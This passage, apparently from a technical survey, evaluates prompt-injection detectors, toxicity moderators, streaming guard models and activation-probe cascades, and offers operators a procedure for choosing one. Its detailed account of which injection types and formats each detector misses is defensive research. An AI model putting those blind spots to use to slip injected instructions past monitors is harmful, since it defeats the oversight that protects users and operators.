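| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 0.0 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4 | 4.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
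| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3 | 5.4 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2 | 10.3 | 27.8 | 1.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 97.9 | 23.4 | 93.1 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 20.8 | 0.5 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 4.4 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 34.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 11.0 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
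| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 66.9 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

An operator choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which catches 95.1% of the injections in that benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks but catches only 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA.

Liu compared how different benchmarks rank detectors using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For detection rates, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For false positive rates, it was 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, so a detector that often flags harmless outputs from one agent is likely to do so with another. However, a detector's false positive rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on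 agent outputs. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs.

Every detector had large gaps. Liu divided the BIPIA attacks by their goal, and the hardest to detect were those that ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, such as by making it reply in code. Its prompt was about unrequested actions and tasks, which may explain the low rate, but Liu didn't try other wordings.

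The judges did fairly well on the agent benchmarks without special training, though the best small classifiers beat them at far lower cost. AgentDojo appeared six months after the Llama judge's training data ends, so that judge can't have memorised its attacks. When Liu gave the user's request to Sheltron, a small classifier, its false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron accepts such an input, but its model card doesn't describe this use.

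### Why the form of the training text matters

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training text. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. The 95.1% comes from the other half, whose attacks don't appear in the training data. But the attacks in both halves come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of email and table, so PIGuard had already learned what a BIPIA attack looks like.

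PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts. When the attacks were placed inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with the other nine attacks. Training on an attack's wording therefore did not improve detection when that wording appeared inside a product record.

Horizon-Labs shows the opposite pattern. Liu searched the five public sources in Horizon-Labs's training data that contain agent-style injections and found no attack from any of the three benchmarks. Those sources do contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses, the form that AgentDojo and τ-bench attacks take. Prismor, by contrast, learned from prompts. It caught 72.2% of AgentDojo's attacks, which address the model openly, much like direct injections, but only 15.2% of τ-bench's, which look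 less like prompts.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) provides more direct evidence by placing the same instructions in different surroundings. ProtectAI v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. The added length didn't cause the drop, since the instructions scored 0.60 when surrounded by 600 characters of neutral padding and 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text.

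Form can't be the whole explanation. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms, though its model card doesn't mention training on agent data. In Biswas's experiment, it scored the harmless-sounding instructions near zero whether they stood alone or inside a document, so its scores depended more on the attack's wording than on the surrounding text. Liu also could check the training data of only two detectors, and searched only for exact copies.

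The formatting of tool outputs also affects false positives. AgentDojo labels each value in its records, and when Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% while its detection rate at the default threshold barely changed. But at a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks.

### How false alarms stop whole tasks

In a typical setup, when a detector flags any tool output, the system drops that output or stops the task. A task with several outputs therefore has several chances to fail. If the detector flags a share *f* of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, a task with *n* harmless outputs has a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm.

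ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. The 339 outputs came from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. The chance that none of a task's outputs is flagged is therefore 0.699³·⁵, or about 0.29. The detector should stop about 71% of tasks, which is close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. PIGuard flagged, with a score of 1.00, a message confirming a password update that the user had requested.

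The formula tends to overestimate the share of tasks stopped, because false alarms cluster in certain tasks. For PIGuard, which flagged 29.5% of outputs, it predicts that about 71% of tasks would stop, but the measured share was 59.8%. Operators should therefore count stopped tasks directly if they can. The formula is still useful for showing how quickly small error rates add up. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it predicts that about 3% of tasks with 3.5 outputs would stop, but 18% of tasks with 20.

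### What happens when the data changes

Most published detection rates come from test examples that share a source with the training examples. Fomin measured how much this inflates results, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The usual test mixes the datasets and sets some examples aside, and on it a classifier reached an AUC of 0.996. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. When Fomin tested the classifier on each dataset after training it on the other 17, the overall AUC fell to 0.912. With other underlying models, the drop was as large as 16.5 points.

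Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a text came from. For example, it could learn that anything formatted like a corporate email is safe, and it would then classify an attacker's email in that format as safe too. The classifiers here were activation probes, but text classifiers can take the same shortcut.

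A threshold that works on users' messages can also fail on documents. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless direct prompts, and then applied it to emails and tables. ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.5%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 also missed 21.7% of the injections that inserted scams or misinformation, and 69.3% of those that changed the form of the answer, for example into emoji. Biswas also ran the injections on two small open models, and about two in five succeeded. Injections that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

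Biswas emphasises that the detectors classified the attacks they missed as benign with near-total confidence. This follows largely from the thresholds. Prompt Guard 2's threshold was 0.004, so any attack it missed scored below that. At the default threshold of 0.5, it would miss most of the scam and misinformation attacks. Their average score was about 0.09, so at most 19% of them can have scored 0.5 or higher. At 0.004, Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of them.

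The LLM judge in Biswas's study had a problem that is easier to fix, because its threshold was too high for documents. It missed 80.5% of the attacks that changed the form of the answer, but its AUC on them was 0.909, so it usually ranked attacks above harmless documents. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, which left plenty of room to lower the threshold.

Classifiers can also mistake harmless text about security for attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier to an F1 above 0.98 on its own test data. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) The same classifier flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. None of their trained classifiers, at any threshold, reached an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of those prompts. Training on additional harmless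 prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. An operator whose clients include security teams should therefore collect harmless examples from them, although Shire and Kim didn't test whether training on matching examples would solve the problem.

Akinrele and Gowda likewise found that no detector was best everywhere. A model based on DeBERTa came first on a mixture of jailbreaks and ordinary instructions. On another set, in which the harmless texts contained typical attack words, a simple classifier based on word counts had the best overall score. ProtectAI v2 caught none of the attacks in that set at a 1% false-positive rate, though it did well on a more conventional set. Akinrele and Gowda trained their own classifiers on only 694 prompts, so the exact ranking may not hold for larger training sets.

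Agents also acquire new tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the share of test tool calls that involve tools seen in training, since a high share can hide failures on new tools. The paper also tested a published LLM monitor that had not been trained on either of the paper's two datasets. The monitor worked on both, but when it ran on an open model, most of its alerts would be false if attacks made up 2% of traffic.

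All these studies mainly measure fixed sets of attacks, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector lower its detection rate.

### Choosing a detector for one's own traffic

These results suggest a procedure that an operator can carry out with its own agent, at the cost of some engineering time.

1. Collect harmless examples. Replay known tasks with fixed tool calls in a test copy of the system, using emails, reviews and records that staff have written or checked. Add real user messages that reviewers have read, and keep each source separate. A few hundred examples are too few. If a detector flags none of 300 outputs, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%. In Liu's AgentDojo test, the 1% threshold depended on about six harmless outputs, and the 95% interval for the Llama judge's detection rate ran from 27% to 75%.

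2. Plant attacks wherever an outsider can write, such as email bodies, product names and calendar entries. Include attacks that order an action, set an unrelated task or change the answer. Replay the same tool calls and label the outputs by comparing them with the clean versions.

3. Check what each candidate detector was trained on. If the training data includes a public benchmark, or text generated in the same way, ignore the score on that benchmark. Where the developer doesn't publish the data, rely on newly written attacks.

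4. Run each detector exactly as it would run in production, with the same formatting, segment length and, for a judge, the same prompt. Try removing field labels and markup before the check. If the detector accepts a label for the source of the text, fill it in.

5. Choose a threshold for each source on half of the tasks and measure the results on the other half. Reserve some tools and attack wordings for the second half, so that the test includes things the operator didn't use when setting the threshold.

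6. Compare detection rates with the number of harmless tasks stopped. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 harmless tasks, detector A catches 85% of planted attacks and stops 60 tasks, while detector B catches 70% and stops 5 (the figures are invented). If an alarm ends the task, B is probably the better choice, because A would fail 6% of users who did nothing wrong. If an alarm only means that the user must approve any payment, A may be better, since most tasks don't involve one.

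7. Run the chosen detector on live traffic for a few weeks without letting it block anything. Review its alarms and a sample of the texts it passed, and add the mistakes to the test set. Repeat the test whenever the detector, the judge's prompt, a tool or the format of its outputs changes.

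## Detecting toxic output while the model is writing

An application can hold back a tool output until an injection detector has checked it, because nobody is waiting to read it. But most applications display an answer as the model writes it, and *PGuard* (2026) points out that a verdict after the last word can't prevent harm from text the user has already seen. Judging unfinished text avoids this delay but causes false alarms of its own. With either method, the operator first has to decide what counts as toxic.

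### Categories and severity levels

OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint, a service that scores any text sent to it in thirteen fixed categories. Its "hate" category covers attacks based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste, but not age. Hateful content about other groups, such as chess players in OpenAI's own example, counts as harassment. If the classifier follows these definitions, an operator that blocks only hate will let "Pensioners are parasites" through, while one that also blocks harassment will stop it. A service for novelists might allow the sentence as a character's line under any category.

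Other detectors group harms differently. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a family of guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its "Unethical Acts" category includes hate speech, insults, threats and harassment, but also defamation and some misinformation. An operator that wants alarms only for abuse therefore can't get them from that label.

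Qwen3Guard classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial texts count as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labelled under a fairly permissive policy, the largest model's F1 was 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the stricter Aegis set, it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. A low benchmark score may therefore mean only that the benchmark's policy differs from the model's.

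The Qwen team trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient, then applied the "controversial" label to texts that the strict and lenient models classified differently. People wouldn't necessarily disagree about the same texts, so an operator should read a sample of texts with this label before choosing a mode.

A usable policy has to specify which groups it protects, whether it permits quotation, fiction and replies to abuse, and what happens at each severity level. OpenAI warns that even a model's refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, and advises operators to treat scores as signals instead of blocking automatically based on them.

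### Fixed categories or a written policy

Some detectors let the operator supply the definition of harm. The table compares four products, with Qwen3Guard's two versions listed separately.

| Detector | Who defines harm | Can it judge an unfinished answer? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI, in thirteen categories | With streamed answers, scores arrive only at the end |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | The operator, in a written policy | Designed for complete text |
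| Llama Guard (Meta) | Whoever writes the policy in its prompt | Designed for complete text |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | The Qwen team; the operator chooses strict or loose | Designed for complete text |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | The same | Yes, at every token |

A written policy suits the novelists' service better than a fixed list, but it makes the operator responsible for the wording. Like an LLM judge's prompt, the policy text needs a version number and a new test after each edit.

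With fixed categories, the supplier can change the results without the operator's knowledge. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind "omni-moderation-latest", the name operators normally use, and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that moderation could change over time without documentation. Moderation also varied within OpenAI, whose moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

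OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy by category as the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarises what share of alarms are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more harmful texts, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment and 0.790 for hate, but 0.637 for harassment with threats. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so the gap may exaggerate how much harder threats are to recognise. The tests date from September 2024 and include no text from recent models.

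### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API was for years the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia. It scored the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1, free of charge and eventually in 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, including comments on the New York Times website. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to another tool. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool and its own new priorities.

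*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. In 83 of them, researchers tested it against other detectors, and 18 were critiques. The other 140 used it as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. It announced updates only in a discussion group, and said it could not announce all of them there. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which left 49% fewer toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark. If a developer's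 new model scored better than last year's, the cause might have been an improvement in the model, a change in Perspective, or both.

The score was also hard to interpret. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators could apply the label if only one of these conditions was true. Jigsaw normalised scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance of toxicity in ordinary traffic. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of each text. Many chatbot answers are longer, and abuse past that point would not have affected the score.

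Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. *Toxic Bias* (2023) showed that it also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Because Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were or how they worked, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues could not tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused such differences.

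Their paper argues for publicly governed tools but doesn't test any replacement. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more about the tool than its competitors did about theirs. Closed alternatives could be just as biased.

An operator that still uses Perspective should score a sample of its own traffic with both Perspective and the replacement before the closure, and have people label the texts on which the two disagree. The old threshold won't carry over, because a score of 0.7 from one detector has no fixed relation to 0.7 from another. Rescoring the same few hundred texts every week is also worthwhile, because a change in their scores probably means the supplier has changed the model.

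### Dialect, identity and language

Toxicity detectors often respond to words that frequently appear in abuse, regardless of how the speaker uses them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators were part of the cause, since they labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect. Another team found that a widely used toxicity service scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

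*How AI Fails* (2025) shows that, at any threshold, the model it examines flags one group more often for saying the same thing in a different dialect. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms for everyone, but it also lets through more of the abuse aimed at that group.

Commercial moderation services have similar problems. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, including Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint, with more than five million queries. The services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to abuse, and missed too much implied hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better.

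OpenAI used sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" to try to reduce its model's dependence on group names. The sentence is hateful when the subject is a demographic group and harmless when it is "black blanket". Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says this reduced the bias only to some degree.

Most of this research used text written by people. In a model's answers, dialect matters mainly when the model imitates its user or drafts a message for them. Group names and quoted abuse are more common, because people ask assistants to explain why a term is offensive or to summarise how a group was persecuted. Hate speech written by models may also be harder to detect. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors struggled with output from newer language models, which use a larger vocabulary.

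Performance also varies by language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on sentences in eleven languages, all written or checked by native speakers. The harmful sentences implied hate without slurs or explicit insults, while the harmless ones resembled hate, for example by quoting it to object to it. The table gives percentages for two guard models, Qwen3Guard-Gen (8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard.

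| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| German | 31.0 | 15.9 | 65.4 | 5.5 |
| Mandarin | 23.0 | 24.3 | 61.2 | 5.7 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard misses more than three quarters of the hate in romanised Hindi, even though Hindi speakers get the fewest false alarms, so false alarms alone are a misleading measure of how well it serves them. The 8-billion-parameter version was substantially better than the smallest one at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones in nine languages, but hardly any better in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

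These sentences are much harder than ordinary traffic, and both guard models were built to judge requests to an assistant under a broad safety policy, so the rates don't predict performance in production. Two of the three authors also work for a company that builds safety detectors. Even so, the results usefully qualify the Qwen team's own multilingual test of answers, where the same model's strict-mode F1 was 78.4 in English and 77.2 in Arabic. That test covers many kinds of harm, so a model can score well overall despite a weakness in one of them.

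An operator comparing a detector's error rates across languages needs enough examples in each language. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that with 100 examples per language, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance. With 400 examples per language, the average gap falls to 4.6 points.

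### Checking the answer, the sentence or the token

A detector that reads the complete answer has the most context, but the user sees nothing until the check is over. If the model writes 40 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 12.5 seconds to write. Checking the answer repeatedly as it grows shortens the wait but repeats work. A detector that rereads from the beginning every 32 tokens reads about 4,340 tokens to cover the same answer.

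Checking each token allows the earliest intervention, but a token often means little without the words after it. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that stops an answer about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". Checking each sentence is a compromise, since a sentence usually contains a complete thought and is short.

For fixed lists of forbidden text, *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a release rule that makes the same decisions on a stream as a check of the buffered text would. An operator could use it to block a short list of slurs that should never be displayed, even when the model sends a word in two pieces. The rule can't detect a paraphrase or distinguish a quotation from an insult.

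### Qwen3Guard-Stream: a label for every token

Qwen3Guard-Stream processes the conversation alongside the main model and has two classification heads, small components that turn its internal numbers into labels. One head classifies the user's message once it is complete, and the other classifies the answer after every token. Both heads output a severity level and a category.

To train the second head, the Qwen team had to find the token at which each harmful answer became harmful. They cut the answer after each token and had several language models continue it. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. An LLM judge then had to classify the text up to that point as already unsafe, without predicting what came next. The team labelled the first token that passed both tests, and every later token, as harmful.

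On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete text. Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, which also read complete text, scored 70.7 and 67.5. In 86.0% of cases, the streaming detector first flagged harm in the sentence that people had marked as its start. A model's reasoning text was harder to judge because it is long and informal, and the detector flagged harm within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of those cases.

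### SentGuard: releasing one sentence at a time

SentGuard, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built for streamed answers, works like this:

1. The model writes into a hidden buffer until it reaches punctuation that ends a chunk, roughly a short sentence.
2. SentGuard judges the user's request and the answer up to that point, while the model writes the next chunk.
3. If the text is safe, the application displays the chunk. Otherwise it stops the answer or has it revised.

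Each check takes 36 milliseconds. The average test answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. At speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, running the checks while the model keeps writing adds only the 36 milliseconds needed to check the last chunk. At higher speeds, the model can finish a chunk before the previous check is over, and at 320 tokens a second the delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

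Those figures measure the time until the whole answer is finished. The user also waits for the first chunk, which takes about a quarter of a second at 40 tokens a second.

Yu and colleagues compared detectors on five test sets. These are the averages, in percent:

| Detector | Unsafe answers caught within the first two sentences | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5 | 7.4 |
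| WildGuard | 80.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 77.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 69.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted as a judge | 66.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.1 | 11.5 |

When judging fragments, several detectors designed for complete text flagged far more safe answers than SentGuard did. Training on fragments seems to be the main reason SentGuard detects unsafe answers early. On WildGuardTest, one of the five test sets, a version of SentGuard trained only on complete answers caught 61.3% of unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 88.7% for the full system.

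SentGuard's developers ran this comparison, and one of the five sets is their own. When an answer is caught "within two sentences", the user may already have read the first. SentGuard caught an average of 80.1% at the first sentence, before the application displayed anything.

### StreamGuard: forecasting where an answer is going

Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained to detect the point at which text has become harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, which instead estimates how harmful the rest of the text is likely to be. For example, an answer that begins "The trouble with those people is that they" contains no insult yet, but one probably follows.

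For each unfinished answer in its training data, four language models each wrote four continuations. A judge gave every completed version a harm score from 0 to 1, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average:

*V* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₆) / 16

If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the training target is 0.75. In use, StreamGuard reads the text so far and produces the score directly, without writing any continuations. This takes 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the model and hardware.

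On a set of 813 unsafe answers, the 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard raised an alarm before the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size did so in 89.9% of cases and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard's average F1 across six sets of answers was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On harmless answers chosen to look dangerous, StreamGuard's false-positive rate was 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream's was 4.6%, so the improvement didn't come from flagging more harmless text.

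Forecasting makes the operator's preferences matter more. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard to predict the worst continuation instead of the average, timely alarms rose to 95.1%, but the false-positive rate also rose, to 6.8%. A Qwen3Guard model scored the continuations, so StreamGuard also learned much of Qwen's policy. An operator with a different policy would need to score the continuations again.

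The results for all three systems cover abuse and other harms, such as weapon instructions, so they don't show how well each system detects toxic output alone. An operator would have to measure that separately.

### How small errors stop harmless answers

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens in an answer, as it does with the number of tool outputs in a task. A detector that has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each token and stops the answer at the first flag would stop about 39% of harmless 500-token answers (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), assuming its errors are independent.

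Qwen3Guard-Stream requires flags on two consecutive tokens. If each harmless token has a 0.001 chance of being falsely flagged and errors are independent, the chance that both tokens in a pair are falsely flagged is one in a million. A 500-token answer has 499 such pairs, so the detector would stop about one in 2,000 harmless answers.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because the detector reads almost the same text at one token as at the next. Whatever misled it at "overdose" is still there a word later. For 500-token answers, the next table keeps the average false-alarm chance at 0.1% per token but varies the chance that one false flag is immediately followed by another.

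| Chance that another false flag follows | Answers stopped by one flag | Answers stopped by two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 39% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 22% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

When errors are correlated, they fall in fewer answers, so the one-flag rule does less harm. Correlation also removes most of the benefit of waiting for a second flag, and at 90% correlation the two rules stop almost the same answers.

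Kavumba and colleagues' results suggest that real errors cluster. In their tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6% of the harmless answers chosen to look dangerous, even under the two-flag rule. If errors were independent, that rate in 500-token answers would require a false-alarm chance of about 1% per token, and the one-flag rule would then stop more than 99% of the same answers.

A second check helps more if it uses different information. In FreoStream, when the token-level detector flags an answer, a separate reasoning step predicts the rest of it, and the system stops the answer only if both judge it unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 28.4% on average, while FreoStream, which is built on it, blocked 7.2%. The larger Qwen3Guard-Stream blocked 11.4% without the extra step, so a bigger model can also provide much of that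 gain. The main model keeps writing during the second check, so the application has to hold back the suspicious text or the user may read it before the check finishes.

As with stopped tasks, operators can run the detector on several thousand harmless answers from their own service and count how many it stops, which avoids having to estimate the correlation between errors. The sample should include long answers in their usual proportion, because longer answers are more likely to be stopped. If errors are independent and a single flag stops an answer, the detector that stops 39% of harmless 500-token answers would stop 86% of harmless 2,000-token answers.

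## Screening all traffic cheaply with activation probes and cascades

Most of the detectors described so far are separate models, so running one on all traffic means every text is processed twice, once by the main model and once by the detector. An activation probe avoids most of the second computation by reusing numbers the main model has already produced. A cascade reduces it by sending only suspicious texts to the detector that needs more compute.

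### What a probe reads

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which reflects the token and the text before it. The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

Here *h*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The second line converts the raw score *z*ₜ into a number between 0 and 1, so 2 becomes 0.88 and −4 becomes 0.02. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations and fits the probe's weights, leaving the model unchanged.

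*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built at Anthropic, estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a guard model, would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

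### Smoothing the scores

A probe scores every token, so one odd token could stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over a window of *M* tokens during training, with *M* = 16:

*a*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*

Suppose the word "overdose" in a medical answer scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −4 each. Alone, the word's score would correspond to a probability above 0.999. The average over all 16 tokens is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.04, so the answer continues.

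In live use they replace the window with an exponential moving average, because the software then has to store only one number per request:

*e*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*e*ₜ₋₁

A larger α makes the average more sensitive to a single spike. At α = 0.5, the "overdose" spike would raise the average from −4 to 2 and trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. At α = 0.12, which is closer to a 16-token window, the average would rise only to about −2.6.

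Training labels apply to whole exchanges, so if an answer turns abusive only in its last sentence, a naive training method teaches the probe that the polite opening is abusive too. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error by e^(*a*ₜ/τ), with the constant τ set to 1. A token with an average *a*ₜ of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −4, so the polite opening has almost no influence. In their tests, combining this weighting with smoothing let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

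### Cascades and what they cost

In a two-stage cascade, a cheap detector scores everything and a costlier one checks what the first can't settle. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study from Google DeepMind, use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the text passes.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model decides.
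- If the score is τ₂ or higher, the system flags the text without asking the language model.

The two-threshold rule works with any detector as the first stage. The poisoned kettle review scored 0.61 and was allowed through because it fell below the only threshold, 0.80. With τ₁ at 0.30 and τ₂ at 0.95, its score would have fallen between the two, and the review would have gone to an LLM judge.

If the cheap detector costs *c*₁ per text, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of texts goes on to the expensive one, the average cost per text is:

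*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

An earlier version of Anthropic's cascade had a first stage at about one third of the second stage's price, and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the second stage's price as 1, the cost is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, or 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that bill, so making it cheaper saves more than escalating less:

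| Price of first stage | Share escalated | Cost, compared with second stage on everything |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 10% | 43% |
| One third | 5% | 38% |
| Almost nothing (a probe) | 10% | 10% |
| Almost nothing (a probe) | 5.5% | 5.5% |

A cascade can also miss attacks because the second detector checks only what the first one flags. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Improving the second stage can't recover the 5% that the first stage missed. The first stage's threshold should therefore be low, which is practical because a false alarm there leads to one extra check, not a refused request.

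### Anthropic's and Google's systems

Anthropic's later version uses a linear probe as the first stage and a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second. For escalated exchanges, it combines their raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. It keeps the probe's score because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers ranked attacks more similarly than a probe and a text classifier did.

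They tested the system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The whole system flagged 0.05%, which is an upper limit on the false alarm rate because some flags may have been correct. A shadow deployment doesn't show how many harmful requests the system missed unless someone also labels a sample of the requests it passed.

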